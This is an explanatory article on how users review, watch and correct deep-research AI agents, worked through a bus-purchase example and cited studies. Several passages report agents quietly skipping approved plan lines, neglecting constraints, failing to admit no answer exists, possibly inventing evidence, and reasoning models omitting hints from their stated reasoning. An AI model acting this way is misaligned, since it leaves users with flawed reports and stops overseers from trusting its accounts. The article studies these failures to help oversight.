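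How often people edit seems to depend heavily on the setting. In the experiment by He and colleagues, 104 of the 121 participants who could edit did so at least once, after a tutorial and with a bonus at stake. Google's users had neither, and most started the research without editing the plan. Laboratory results are therefore a poor guide to how many people would edit a plan in a product, and probably overstate the number.

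Success is also harder to measure than for an errand, which has a correct outcome fixed in advance, because someone who edits a research plan may be changing what they want. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study of twelve employees of a large technology firm using Magentic-UI, adjusted its criteria for a correct answer to the changes each user made. A good test of plan editing in deep research would need to do something similar, since a grader who marks the report only on cost would give no credit for the officer's winter edit.

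Extra revisions to a plan don't reliably help when the system makes them, either. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that works out what evidence each section needs before the section is drafted. Refining the plan further had mixed results across categories of report quality.

Mozannar and colleagues hypothesize that planning together could help in four ways: exposing ambiguity, bringing in what the user knows, drawing on the user's skill at planning, and making the run easier to supervise. The evidence above suggests that bringing in the user's knowledge is the most promising of these for deep research. Users can make a real difference when they know something the system doesn't, but merely polishing its plan adds little and may make it worse.

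### A six-line plan for the buses

Suppose the system answers the officer's question with this plan (constructed for illustration):

1. Compare purchase prices for electric and diesel buses.
2. Estimate the cost of chargers and a stronger grid connection at the depot.
3. Compare energy and maintenance costs over fifteen years.
4. Identify government grants for electric buses.
5. Compare lifetime carbon emissions, including battery production.
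6. Review the experience of other towns and recommend whether to switch.

The plan is decent, and most people would press start, but it doesn't include a check that the buses can complete the town's routes in January. Line 6 makes the omission harder to spot because the experience of other towns could include cold weather. However, the system could complete that line using only towns with mild winters.

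The officer could repair the plan with an edit like this:

> Before the recommendation, find the range that operators have recorded in towns with average January temperatures below −10 °C, not manufacturers' figures. Compare the recorded range with our longest daily route, 210 km. Don't recommend replacing every bus if some can't finish their routes.

The first sentence adds a search and rules out the least reliable source for it. The second supplies the local figure. The third connects the new evidence to the recommendation. Without that sentence, the report could mention winter range and still recommend a full switch. A shorter edit such as "also consider the climate" would be much weaker, and the system might reasonably interpret it as a request for more on carbon emissions.

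The extra line can leave fewer searches for the others. If Google's typical 80 searches are split evenly, each line gets about 13 in a six-line plan and about 11 in a seven-line plan. The agent doesn't have to divide them evenly, but if the council already has a list of grants, the officer might as well delete line 4.

Suppose the officer instead changes line 1 to "Conduct a comprehensive analysis of vehicle acquisition costs" and moves emissions above grants. The system would look up the same prices, grants and emissions figures, and the plan would still leave out winter. Making these edits may give the officer more confidence in the report without good reason.

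An edit can also make the report worse. The officer might delete line 2 because the depot already has electricity, not realising that charging a whole fleet can take far more power than the existing connection supplies. The report would then understate the cost of switching. Participants in the experiment by He and colleagues used the delete button 394 times, compared with 309 for the add and split buttons combined. This doesn't prove that deletions caused the drop in quality, but it is a reason for non-experts to recheck a line that looks unnecessary before deleting it.

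### How to read a plan before approving it

The order matters, because it is hard to think of what is missing after reading a list that looks complete. This should take a few minutes for a decision like the officer's, and much less for a question of idle curiosity:

1. Before submitting the request, write down the decision and the two or three facts that could change it. This also takes the pressure off in ChatGPT, where the countdown may already be running once the plan appears.
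2. Look for each of those facts in the plan. If a line might cover one but doesn't have to, as with line 6 above, make it explicit.
3. Split any line that combines two jobs, if both matter. The currency plan failed for this reason, and although research agents can do more than one thing per step, a separate line makes an omission easier to see.
4. Check that the chosen sources could contain the answers, and add any local facts that the web won't have.
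5. Read the revised plan. In Google's products the system rewrites the plan after a request for changes, so confirm that the new line is there and that the others survived.

If the plan passes the first four checks, it is best to approve it unchanged. An edit made only to show involvement adds some risk and no benefit.

This is why a lack of edits is weak evidence that someone didn't read the plan. The time they took to approve it is better evidence. Six lines like the ones above come to about 60 words, which most people read in around 15 seconds, so an approval after three seconds can't have involved much reading. Equally quick approvals for a trivial question and a major purchase are also suspicious, as are edits that only ever change the wording. One participant in the study by He and colleagues admitted, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

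When the decision matters, a colleague can check how carefully the plan was reviewed by asking the approver to name one thing it doesn't cover. Any plan short enough to read leaves something out, so an approver who compared it with their own list of facts should be able to answer, while one who only confirmed that it looked sensible will probably struggle.

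## What the agent still decides after the plan is approved

If the officer has added the line on winter range and pressed start, the plan now includes the right question. Whether the report answers it depends on how closely the agent follows the plan, and on many choices that a six-line plan can't settle.

### A plan is text, not a program

A language model reads an approved plan as text, alongside the user's request and the pages it has found so far. It usually follows the plan because it was trained to follow instructions, but a plan given only as text doesn't prevent it from doing something else. For example, the prompt for *DeepPlanner* (2025), a research system, requires the agent to write a plan first and execute it strictly, but also lets it change the plan as evidence comes in. The agent has to work out which instruction applies.

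*Universal Deep Research* (2025) describes a prototype that enforces a plan more strictly. It turns the user's written research strategy into code that controls the order of the steps. The code guarantees that a step runs, but the step may still find nothing useful.

As of 1 November 2026, Google's developer documentation describes plan review as control over the direction of research "before the agent starts its work". The documentation doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep to an approved plan, and its section on costs says the agent "autonomously determines how much reading and searching is necessary". Anthropic's engineering account describes changes of strategy as a normal part of a run.

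### How Anthropic's lead agent carries out its plan

That account dates from June 2025, and the plan in it is the lead agent's own. Still, a plan that a user had approved would have to pass through similar steps:

1. The lead agent thinks through its approach and saves the plan to memory, outside the text it is currently working with. The system cuts that text off once it exceeds 200,000 tokens, and the plan could otherwise disappear with it.
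2. The lead agent writes a task for each subagent. According to Anthropic, a task needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. The lead agent typically starts three to five subagents at once.
3. Each subagent searches, judges what it has found, and adjusts its next query. It then returns a condensed version of its findings.
4. The lead agent reads the findings and decides whether it needs more. It can stop, create more subagents or change its strategy.

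Saving the plan to memory keeps the lead agent from losing it, but doesn't prevent the agent from revising it in the fourth step.

A good plan can go wrong at the second step even if no one changes it. In early versions of Anthropic's system, the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. All three had arguably followed the instruction. Anthropic responded by having the lead agent write more detailed tasks.

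The step "Review the experience of other towns" in the officer's plan is just as vague. One subagent might study a pilot project from 2016 while two others read about the same large city. The officer couldn't see this on an approval screen that shows only the plan, because the error is in the task descriptions. In the 2025 design, the lead agent also couldn't redirect subagents while they worked, so a bad task wasted a whole round of searching. Anthropic expected to make the design more flexible, so this may have changed.

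The lead agent also decides how much work to put into the question. In its prompt, Anthropic suggests using one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research. Under the same plan, the subagents would make 20 to 60 calls in total if the lead agent treated the bus question as a direct comparison, and could make far more if it treated the question as complex research.

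### How closely agents follow a plan

*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) classifies 570 errors that experts had marked in 117 runs of an open-source research agent from Hugging Face. In the two sets of runs combined, 126 errors (22%) involved a failure to follow the plan, and only 31 (5%) involved a bad plan. The experts had rated 93 of the 126 as high-impact.

This limits the value of plan approval, because a user who reviews a plan can catch flaws in it but not the agent's later failure to follow it. But the four-to-one ratio shouldn't be taken too literally, because the agent wrote its own plans, the questions had short factual answers, and one error could count under several headings. A user may also object to a plan that an expert would consider technically sound, as the officer did.

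*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested the same thing on tasks other than research. Three models wrote plans for simulated household chores, web tasks and software repairs. Each model was then given its plan as text and acted one step at a time. An automatic checker counted a plan as preserved if the model carried out every checkable step in order, even if it took other actions in between.

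On three of the four sets of tasks, the models preserved between 12% and 45% of their plans. They preserved longer plans less often. On Mind2Web, a set of web tasks, they preserved 25 to 39% of plans with four or five steps, but only 13 to 31% of plans with six or seven, which is about the length of the officer's plan.

These figures look worse than they are, because one missed step fails the whole plan. If a model had an independent 80% chance of following each step, it would follow all six steps of a plan only about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). The checker was also unreliable. Its agreement with two human judges was 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the judges' agreement with each other was only 0.35, so even people seem to find it hard to tell whether an agent has followed a plan.

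Coding agents also often struggle to follow plans, according to *From Plan to Action* (2026), which analyses 21,120 of their runs and concludes that plans clearly matter for success.

The closest evidence on commercial products comes from *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used the traces visible to users to reconstruct what six research agents did on 100 questions chosen to provoke errors. They checked which of the restrictions in each question the agent had addressed at all. For example, an agent asked for full-time jobs neglects that restriction if it never considers whether the jobs are full-time. Gemini neglected 18.8% of restrictions, Perplexity 18.4% and OpenAI's agent 4.2%. The study didn't test Claude.

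Actions that contradicted or misread the request were much rarer for Gemini, at 0.4% of all actions, and made up 3 to 4% for the other two. The percentages have different bases, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the officer should worry more about the agent quietly skipping the winter line than about it researching something absurd. However, Zhan and colleagues measured the runs against the user's question, and none of these studies measured how well a product follows an approved plan.

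### What a plan line leaves open

Even an agent that follows every line of the approved plan runs many searches the user didn't choose. If the plan has six lines, a typical Google run would average about 13 searches per line, and the Max version, at 160 searches, would average about 27. These are estimates based on an assumed plan length.

The number of searches an agent runs after approval is only a rough measure of how much control the user has lost. Many searches are interchangeable. For example, "electric bus winter range" and "battery bus range cold weather" will return many of the same pages. Others matter a great deal, because an early search can determine the next ten. People who give a question to a human researcher don't choose the search terms either, and they rarely mind.

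A count of searches leaves out the more important choices. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that decides after each round of reading whether to follow up, switch perspective or stop. The agent also judges how credible its sources are and resolves conflicts between them. Four of these choices could easily change the officer's report.

The first decision is which sources to trust. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early agents consistently chose pages designed to rank highly in search results over more authoritative sources, such as academic papers. Anthropic added guidance on source quality to its prompts, which helped. The officer's edit settled this for winter range, but the agent still decides which sources to trust for the plan's other lines.

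The agent also has to decide when to stop searching. Anthropic saw early agents continue after they had enough information, and others search endlessly for sources that didn't exist. Stopping too soon is harder for the user to notice, because a paragraph based on two searches can sound as confident as one based on thirty. An agent may also fail to report that it found nothing. Zhan and colleagues included 25 questions with conditions that no answer could meet, and gave each product two attempts to recognise this. Gemini never did, OpenAI's agent did for 28% of the questions and Perplexity for 32%. If no operator has published winter figures, the officer can't count on the agent to report that.

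The agent decides what to do when sources conflict, and that choice can reverse its recommendation. In an invented example, a bus has an advertised range of 300 km, and the town's longest daily route is 210 km. One operator reports losing 20% of the range in January, which leaves 240 km, and another reports losing 45%, which leaves 165 km. The agent could pick the newer figure, average the two, report both, or find out why they differ. Averaging gives about 203 km, which is too short for the route and matches neither operator's experience. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), a paper from the AI Agent Team at the Chinese phone maker OPPO, classified the failures in about 1,000 research reports. In about 9% of those failures, the agent had not cross-checked important or conflicting information.

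Finally, the agent decides what to leave out. Zhan and colleagues grouped similar passages that the agents had retrieved and compared groups that were about equally relevant. The agents ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones, so they favoured points that many pages repeat. They also used less of what they found late in a run, even when it was more relevant. The agent may therefore leave out evidence on winter range, because far more pages discuss the price of electric buses and the officer's added line comes near the end of the plan.

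### The case for letting the agent depart from the plan

Anthropic calls research path-dependent. Each finding can change the next search, so the right steps are very hard to list beforehand, and a plan written before any reading is partly a guess.

The bus question shows why this is a good argument. The officer's plan assumes that cabin heating drains the battery. Suppose the agent discovers that some cold towns heat their buses with small fuel-burning heaters and lose much less range. The plan doesn't mention fuel-burning heaters, so an agent that followed it strictly would leave out something the officer would want to know.

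*Explore Before Committing* (2026) offers some support. It traces failed runs back to the earliest error from which the agent couldn't recover. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts, about 78% of failures came from the early choice of search direction, compared with only about 6% on GAIA, a set of more varied questions. Committing early is therefore much riskier for some questions than for others. But the agents in these runs had chosen their own directions and still failed, even though they were free to change course. This is better evidence for exploring before writing a plan than for ignoring the plan afterwards.

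In the OPPO team's figures, rigid planning accounted for 5.6% of failures, while misunderstanding the user's requirements accounted for 10.6%. Rigidity therefore doesn't look like the main problem there either.

The main objection to flexibility is that the agent may depart from the plan in a way the user would have refused. Suppose it finds few range records from towns below −10 °C. It might use records from towns where January averages around freezing, or fall back on manufacturers' figures. Either would be a reasonable response to scarce evidence, just as following the lead on heaters is, but the officer had edited the plan to rule out manufacturers' figures.

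The heaters are another way to reach the officer's goal, while the warmer towns change a condition the officer had set. If the plan lists conditions without reasons, an agent can't reliably tell the two apart. The officer could help by adding a few words, such as "because our buses have to run on the coldest days", which would show that the temperature isn't negotiable and that a different heating system would be relevant.

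Oota and colleagues' results allow a rough test of how much flexibility is worth. Besides giving models the plan as text, they built software that made the model follow a fixed plan, and other software that let it revise the remaining steps after each one. These are average success rates over the three models, calculated from their results:

| Tasks | Plan as text | Fixed plan, enforced | Enforced, with revision after each step |
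|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores (ALFWorld) | 39% | 54% | 62% |
| Web tasks (Mind2Web) | 4% | 8% | 7% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 24% | 31% | 27% |
| Web tasks (WebArena) | 37% | 34% | 36% |

On three of the four task sets, enforcing a fixed plan worked better than giving the model the plan as text. Letting the model revise the plan clearly helped further only on household chores, and it did worse than the fixed plan on software repairs. Research is more open-ended than any of these tasks, so revision should help more there. Still, the results give reason to doubt that holding an agent to its plan must make it less capable.

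### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is for the officer to ask the agent to end its report with a short table that lists each plan line, whether the agent answered it, and any condition it changed. The table would take a minute to read and would show whether the agent skipped the winter line, but only after the run is over.

The agent's account of its departures from the plan may also be wrong. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) points out that current logs don't explicitly link what an agent did to the reasoning behind it, which makes its explanations hard to check. The officer can at least check the table against the report. If the table lists operators' records among the sources the agent used, the report's citations should lead to some.

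The agent could also ask again when the scope changes. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues for this kind of arrangement, in which a person revises the plan at milestones, because agents plan more reliably over short stretches than over long, unchecked ones. As with any clarifying questions, too many wear the officer out, and one that arrives during a meeting can stall the run. It would be better for the agent to ask only before dropping a line or relaxing a condition, and to continue with the other lines while it waits.

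The user could also make a few lines binding and leave the rest open. The danger is that the agent then spends most of its searches on evidence that doesn't exist, or invents some to satisfy the requirement. A binding line therefore needs a way out. Google gives similar advice to developers, who should tell the agent how to handle missing data, for example by stating that a figure is unavailable instead of estimating it. The officer's line might read:

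> The report must include the range that operators recorded in towns with average January temperatures below −10 °C. If you find fewer than three such towns, report what you found and say that the evidence is thin. Don't substitute warmer towns or manufacturers' figures. You may add to, merge or reorder the other lines of the plan.

In a product that treats the plan as text, this is still only a firmly worded request. To make it binding, the provider would need software that holds back the report until the agent has dealt with the line. That software could easily check that the agent ran a search on winter range, but checking that the records came from cold enough towns would probably take a second model, which could make its own mistakes and would add to the cost of every run.

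For most users, one or two binding lines in the plan and a table of departures from it seem best, because neither requires them to be present during the run. Having the agent ask again is worth adding when a mistake would have serious consequences and the user is still available to answer.

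## Watching a run and changing its course

A binding plan line and a table of departures both work without the officer watching the run. An officer who does watch may do better, by noticing that the agent is neglecting winter range and correcting this before the agent writes the report. This requires the product to show enough of the run to reveal the problem and to accept messages during the run.

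### What the products show

A progress trace is whatever a product shows the user about a run. It can list the agent's actions, such as a search for "electric bus winter range", and the pages the agent opened. It can summarise the agent's reasoning, for example that the agent has enough information on prices and will look at grants next. It can also give provisional findings, such as a price per bus, before the agent writes the report.

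The table lists what each provider documents. "Not documented" means only that the pages consulted don't describe it, so the product may still show it.

| Product | Actions | Pages opened | Summaries of reasoning | Provisional findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Steps, in a sidebar | Sources, in the same sidebar | Not documented | Not documented |
| Gemini app | What the agent will do next | Sources read, listed apart from sources used | Live, in a panel | What the agent has learnt so far |
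| Google's developer agent | Not among the listed stream events | Not among the listed stream events | Only if the developer turns them on | Not documented |
| Perplexity | Not documented | Sources being read, live | Live in February 2025 | Key findings, live |
| Claude's Research | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |

OpenAI's launch post of February 2025 describes the ChatGPT sidebar. The November 2026 version of OpenAI's help page says users can follow a run in real time, but doesn't specify what they see. It also describes an activity history that comes with the finished report.

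Google introduced what it calls a thinking panel, where users can follow what the model has found and what it plans to do next. The plans are more useful to someone who might intervene. For example, if the panel shows that the agent will compare grants next, the user can object before the agent runs any searches on them.

Developers who build on Google's agent have to turn on thinking summaries through the `thinking_summaries` setting, which defaults to "none" as of 1 November 2026. Google warns that without them the stream, the live feed of updates from the agent, may provide only the final results. The sample program for a basic run checks every ten seconds whether the run has completed or failed. An application built that way could show its users little more than a waiting sign for 20 minutes.

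Google lists thoughts, report text and generated images as the three types of content in the stream. Even with the setting on, a developer who relies on these can show users what the agent reports about its reasoning, but not a log of its searches.

Perplexity's display has changed since launch. In *Thoughts on Perplexity Deep Research, after 24 hours of heavy use*, Chua liked seeing the model's thoughts during a run. But if he left to start another thread, he couldn't return to the run until the report was ready, and by then Perplexity had hidden the thoughts. Camacho's *What's New in Advanced Deep Research* describes a newer progress display that shows the sources the system is reading, what it is learning and how the report is coming together. Key findings appear during the run, so users can start reviewing them early.

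Camacho's article also states that Perplexity now asks clarifying questions before starting a broad query, which would end the behaviour Chua disliked most. The article is a help page, but this copy is hosted outside Perplexity's domain, so it is weaker evidence than the equivalent pages from OpenAI and Google.

There is little information about how users can watch or redirect a run in Claude. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's help page says Claude will answer in minutes with citations, but doesn't describe what the user sees in the meantime.

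### Which products accept a correction

ChatGPT has the clearest documentation. Its users can interrupt a run at any time to refine the focus, and can change which sources the run may use. OpenAI dates this version to 10 February 2026. It extended an earlier control for interrupting long queries and added the choice of sources. Stan Ventures' *ChatGPT adds live mid query update feature* reproduces the OpenAI post of 5 November 2025 that announced the earlier control and named deep research as one of its main uses. According to TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT as it learns to take feedback on the fly*, users clicked "Update" in the sidebar and typed the new information.

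OpenAI has since brought the idea to ordinary chat. Its *ChatGPT release notes* for 5 March 2026 describe GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model that can outline its plan at the start of a response so that the user can redirect it partway through.

Perplexity lets users add follow-up questions while research is still running, according to Camacho. It is unclear from the article whether the agent changes course in response or the user can only type the next question early.

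According to Google, users can refine the plan before a run starts, and developers can send follow-up questions after the agent returns its report. Neither Google's product page nor its developer documentation describes a way to correct the agent during the run.

Anthropic's help page doesn't mention a way to steer Claude's Research mid-run, and its *Release notes* have no entry on one between October 2025 and November 2026. The notes do refer to "steering" sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the company offers mid-run steering elsewhere. On 16 September 2026, Anthropic also began to make the abilities of Cowork, its agent for longer tasks, available in every Claude conversation. A user who asks Claude for a report may now get one without using Research, and Cowork may handle corrections differently. Until Anthropic documents this, it is safest to write a request to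 Claude as if there will be no chance to correct it.

### What happens to a message sent mid-run

A language model can't read a new message while it is generating text. It takes in the whole conversation so far, produces either some text or a request to use a tool, and stops. The surrounding software then runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. A run with dozens of searches has many of these gaps, and the software can do one of three things with a message that arrives between them:

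1. It can stop the run. The user then sends a new request, and whether the agent keeps what it has found depends on the product.
2. It can add the message to the conversation at the next gap. The model reads the message along with the latest search results and can change its next step.
3. It can hold the message until the run ends, and then treat it as a new request.

Replit's *Message Queue* describes two ways to send a message while its software-writing agent is working. A user can steer, which adds the message to the work in progress, or queue the message until that work is finished. Steering is the default for follow-up messages, and a separate button stops the work. Users can also edit, reorder or delete queued messages, or move an urgent one into the current work.

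In a November 2025 post, OpenAI promised that users could add context "without restarting or losing progress". That sounds like the second option, although OpenAI doesn't describe the mechanism.

Holding a message until the run ends makes sense when the message contains the next task. If the officer types "then draft a one-page summary for the council", the agent should finish the research first. A correction should not be held, because the agent would complete the flawed report before reading what was wrong with it.

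Perplexity reportedly now offers this choice in Computer, its agent for tasks such as building slides and sending emails. This account relies only on Releasebot's *Perplexity Release Notes*, a third-party compilation. Its entry for 6 November 2026 describes a feature that holds messages until Computer finishes its current turn. Users have to enable it in the web version's settings; otherwise, Computer receives messages right away. They can also send a held message early by choosing "Send now". Perplexity's *What is Computer?* doesn't cover messages sent during a task, and it presents Computer as separate from the company's search product, so the feature is poor evidence of how Perplexity's deep research handles follow-up questions.

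An entry in the same collection for 21 September 2026 describes a read-only side chat in Computer, where users can ask about a task without changing it. This separates questions from instructions, which tend to get confused in a single message box. If the officer types "Have you looked at transit operators?" during a deep research run, the agent might take it as a request to do so or just answer no and carry on, so an instruction is safer.

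Subagents can delay a user's message even when the product delivers it at the next gap between steps. In Anthropic's 2025 design, the lead agent couldn't redirect running subagents, so a user's correction could have no effect until the slowest one finished. For example, a subagent reading manufacturers' pages would keep reading them after the user sent a correction.

Sending many messages during a run may also distract the agent. Anthropic found that its early agents distracted each other with excessive updates. A user's messages also take up space in the conversation and can distract from the original request, so one complete correction is likely to work better than several partial ones.

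### What a trace proves

Software records the log of pages opened, which can show when the agent requested a page but not whether it understood the page or used it in the report. The officer can open the same page and check it.

Even a list of sources in a trace can be ambiguous, because it might contain pages the agent read in full, pages it saw only in extracts, or both. The Anthropic agent in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, for instance, cited dozens of pages per report without fetching any.

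Within those limits, logs are very useful for finding out what went wrong. Anthropic's users reported that its agents were missing obvious information, and the engineers couldn't tell whether the cause was bad search queries, poor sources or failing tools. Adding full tracing of the agents' actions let them diagnose the failures. When they watched agents work step by step in simulations, they immediately saw faults such as overly long queries. An officer sees less of the system than an engineer does, but can still spot a run of near-identical searches.

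A summary of reasoning is a different kind of evidence, because a model wrote it. The agent may choose a manufacturer's page because it came first in the search results, while the model writes in the summary that the agent is consulting authoritative technical specifications. Both could be true, and the officer can't tell from the summary which one led the agent to choose the page.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, tested how often reasoning models disclose such influences in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so an honest account of its reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and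 DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Explanations that omitted the hint also tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the amount of detail in an explanation doesn't show that it is complete.

The percentages don't carry over to a current research run, because these models are old and a hint planted in a quiz differs from the ranking of search results. Chen and colleagues also examined the reasoning itself, while products such as Google's developer agent provide a summary of it. The summary can leave out an influence even when the reasoning mentions it.

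Summaries of reasoning are still useful when they state what the system intends to do next, because the officer can check that against the next few actions. If the panel shows a plan to search for operators' records but the log then fills with more manufacturers' pages, the officer should believe the log. The officer shouldn't rely on a stated reason for a past choice, which is much harder to check.

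Provisional findings need the most caution. The agent may report at minute 4 that a bus has a range of 300 km, before it has found winter records that contradict the advertised figure. A finding shown during a run may not have gone through anything like the self-critique that Google's agent applies to its report. An officer who copies the 300 km into a council paper is using the least tested part of the run. But the finding is also a useful warning, because it shows that the agent is relying on advertised range while there is still time to object.

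People may also trust traces too readily. In the experiment by He and colleagues, participants trusted flawed plans as readily as correct ones. They were judging plans rather than live traces, but a summary of reasoning looks just as orderly. Counting the kinds of sources in the log is a more reliable check than judging whether the reasoning sounds sensible.

### Twelve manufacturers and no operators

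Suppose the officer looks at the trace three minutes into the run and sees twelve pages from bus manufacturers and none from transit operators. (The example and its figures are constructed.)

This may be harmless, because the first line of the plan is about purchase prices and manufacturers are an obvious place to start. If the product shows that the agent will turn to operators' winter records next, the officer can leave it alone. If the agent is already working on winter range, or has moved on to the recommendation, the officer should step in. If the trace doesn't show which line the agent is on, the officer should still send a message, because an unnecessary one takes about a minute to type.

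The officer could type:

> For winter range, search for figures that transit operators recorded in towns with average January temperatures below −10 °C, and don't use manufacturers' figures. Look in trial evaluations, annual reports and council papers, for example. Keep the prices you have already found. Base the recommendation on the recorded range, and redo it if you've already drafted it.

The first sentence limits the ban to winter range, since the manufacturers' pages may be fine for prices. The second names documents the agent can search for, which an instruction to "use better sources" would not. The third discourages the agent from restarting the job. The last matters more the later the officer sends the message, because an agent with a finished draft could otherwise add a paragraph on winter without revising its conclusion.

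The officer should also check the source settings. If the run can search only listed sites and none of them belong to operators, the message will have no effect until the officer widens the list, which ChatGPT allows during a run.

To estimate what the correction costs, assume the run takes 20 minutes. The agent spends the first 16 on 80 searches, or five a minute, and the last four on writing. Winter range needs about 11 searches, its even share under a seven-line plan, which take about two minutes. The table gives the minute at which the officer would have a corrected report:

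| Correction sent at | Joins at the next gap | Held until the run ends | Run stopped and restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 3 | 20–22 | 26 | 23 |
| Minute 18 | 24 | 26 | 38 |

At minute 3 the agent has made only 15 of its 80 searches. If it takes the 11 winter searches from the remaining 65, the report arrives on time. If it adds them to the total, the report is two minutes late. Restarting loses only three minutes, so it is a good fallback in a product that doesn't accept corrections but lets the user stop the run. Restarting is even better than sending a correction to a product that accepts the message but holds it.

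By minute 18 the agent is halfway through writing. If the officer interrupts it then, it needs two minutes for more searches and four to rewrite the report, so it finishes four minutes late. Restarting would take another 20 minutes and, on subscriptions with a monthly allowance, might use up a second run. Letting the run finish and then asking for the correction takes only two minutes longer than interrupting. The officer might as well wait, because the finished report may reveal other problems to fix in the same message.

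An early correction is also likely to produce a better report, which the table doesn't show. By minute 19, the conversation is full of advertised ranges and the draft relies on them, so winter records added then may have little effect. The agents that Zhan and colleagues tested tended to neglect late findings. If the town is about to spend millions on buses, it is worth taking 20 minutes for a fresh run with the winter requirement in the request from the start.

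Anthropic notes that its agents can behave differently from one run to the next, even with identical prompts, so a restarted run may miss a good source that the earlier one found. The officer should copy any useful links from the trace before pressing stop and paste them into the new request.

Catching the problem at minute 3 gets the officer a corrected report four to six minutes sooner than asking for the same change after the run. Watching all 20 minutes would take longer than the time saved, so one look after the first few minutes is probably enough for most runs, with a second shortly before the writing starts if the decision is important.

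## Leaving the run and returning to a finished report

If the officer checks the trace early in the run and finds nothing wrong, they can leave for the council meeting. The run continues on the provider's servers. Engineers call this background execution. From then on, only the instructions and limits set beforehand constrain the agent, and the officer's next chance to catch a mistake is when they read the finished report.

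### How a run continues without the user

A program normally sends a request to a server and keeps the connection open until the answer arrives. That works for a chat reply, but a research run usually outlasts the connection. Background execution is more like leaving a car at a garage:

1. The program submits the request. The server immediately returns a job number, before the agent has found anything.
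2. The agent does the research on the provider's servers. The program can disconnect in the meantime, and the user can close the laptop.
3. The program learns that the job has finished or failed.
4. The program uses the job number to collect the report.

The simplest way for the program to learn the outcome is polling, which means repeatedly checking the run's status. At one check every ten seconds, as in Google's sample code, a 20-minute run takes about 120 checks, nearly all of which return "in progress".

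A program can also follow a live stream of updates, which lets it show the user a trace. The stream can break, however. In Google's example, a connection times out after 600 seconds, so the program would have to reconnect at least once during a 20-minute run. Google's sample program saves the job number and the number of the last update, then uses both to reconnect and continue from the same place.

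With a webhook, the provider's server contacts the developer's program when the job is done. OpenAI offers webhooks for its deep research models. Webhooks make repeated checks unnecessary, but the developer needs a server that can receive a message at any time.

As of November 2026, Google requires background mode for its developer agent. OpenAI's August 2026 guide only recommends it, and advises developers who prefer an open connection to set a longer timeout.

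A provider must store a report to hold it for an absent user. Google's background mode works only if the developer allows storage. Google Cloud's *Use the Gemini Deep Research Agent*, which covers the same agent on Google's business platform, lists a seven-day storage period for prompts and reports as of May 2026. OpenAI's background mode keeps the response for roughly ten minutes so that polling works, and OpenAI tells customers who require zero data retention to leave the mode off. An application should therefore collect the report as soon as it is ready and save its own copy. If the application waited for the officer to return from a two-hour meeting, the report might be gone, unless the developer had also used the storage setting that has OpenAI keep logs for 30 days.

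### What the apps promise

As of January 2026, Google gives Gemini app users the clearest assurance that they can leave the chat while they wait for a report, usually for 5 to 10 minutes and longer for complex reports. The web app marks the chat when the report is ready, and the mobile app sends a notification. Users can find past reports only if the Keep Activity setting is on.

OpenAI's November 2026 help page for ChatGPT doesn't mention notifications, leaving the chat or how long a run takes, so the notification and the 5-to-30-minute run time that OpenAI promised at launch may no longer apply. Perplexity's first version kept running when Chua left it for another thread.

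Anthropic's published run times for Claude conflict. In May 2025, *Claude can now connect to your world* announced runs of up to 45 minutes, with most reports finished in 5 to 15. Anthropic's June 2026 help page mentions only that thorough answers arrive "in minutes". *When should I use web search, extended thinking, and Research?*, another Anthropic help page as of June 2026, describes Research as five or more tool calls over 1 to 3 minutes. That would be much faster than in 2025, but the figure may be left over from an earlier version of the feature. Neither help page repeats or withdraws the 45-minute maximum, so anyone with a deadline should still allow for it.

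Neither help page mentions leaving the chat or receiving a notification. According to Anthropic's release notes for 7 July 2026, sessions with its Cowork agent run remotely and continue when the user closes the laptop. Anthropic has since begun to bring Cowork's abilities into ordinary conversations, so this may now apply to many requests for reports, but Anthropic hasn't promised it for Research itself.

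### Research on a schedule

Cowork can also run research on a schedule. Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*, as of 24 November 2026, lists tracking a topic, competitors or industry news among the common uses. Tasks can run hourly, daily, every weekday or weekly, or the user can start them on demand. They run remotely, even while the user's computer is asleep, unless the user ties them to a local folder.

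The officer might ask for a weekly check on new grants for electric buses. When the user sets this up in conversation, Claude may ask questions before it proposes a name, a schedule and instructions. The user reviews these and clicks "Schedule". This review is the user's main control over every later run, since they may be asleep when each one begins.

A misreading in those instructions therefore repeats every week. If the task covers only national grants, each report will be tidy but omit regional grants. Each run is a separate session, so a reply to one week's report may not affect the next, and the officer should correct the task's saved instructions instead. It is sensible to run the task once on demand and read the result closely before letting it run on schedule.

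Permissions can cause a similar gap. If the user has set a connected tool to "Always ask", a scheduled task that needs it may wait for an answer or finish without using the tool. A report written without the council's own documents could look complete, so the instructions should tell Claude to list any source it couldn't use.

### What absence changes

The agent has to guess wherever the request is ambiguous. The officer's plan gives the longest daily route as 210 km, but it's unclear whether that includes the empty trips to and from the depot. The officer could have clarified this in one message. If those trips add 25 km, a bus with a winter range of 240 km would finish the day with 5 km to spare, which no sensible operator would schedule.

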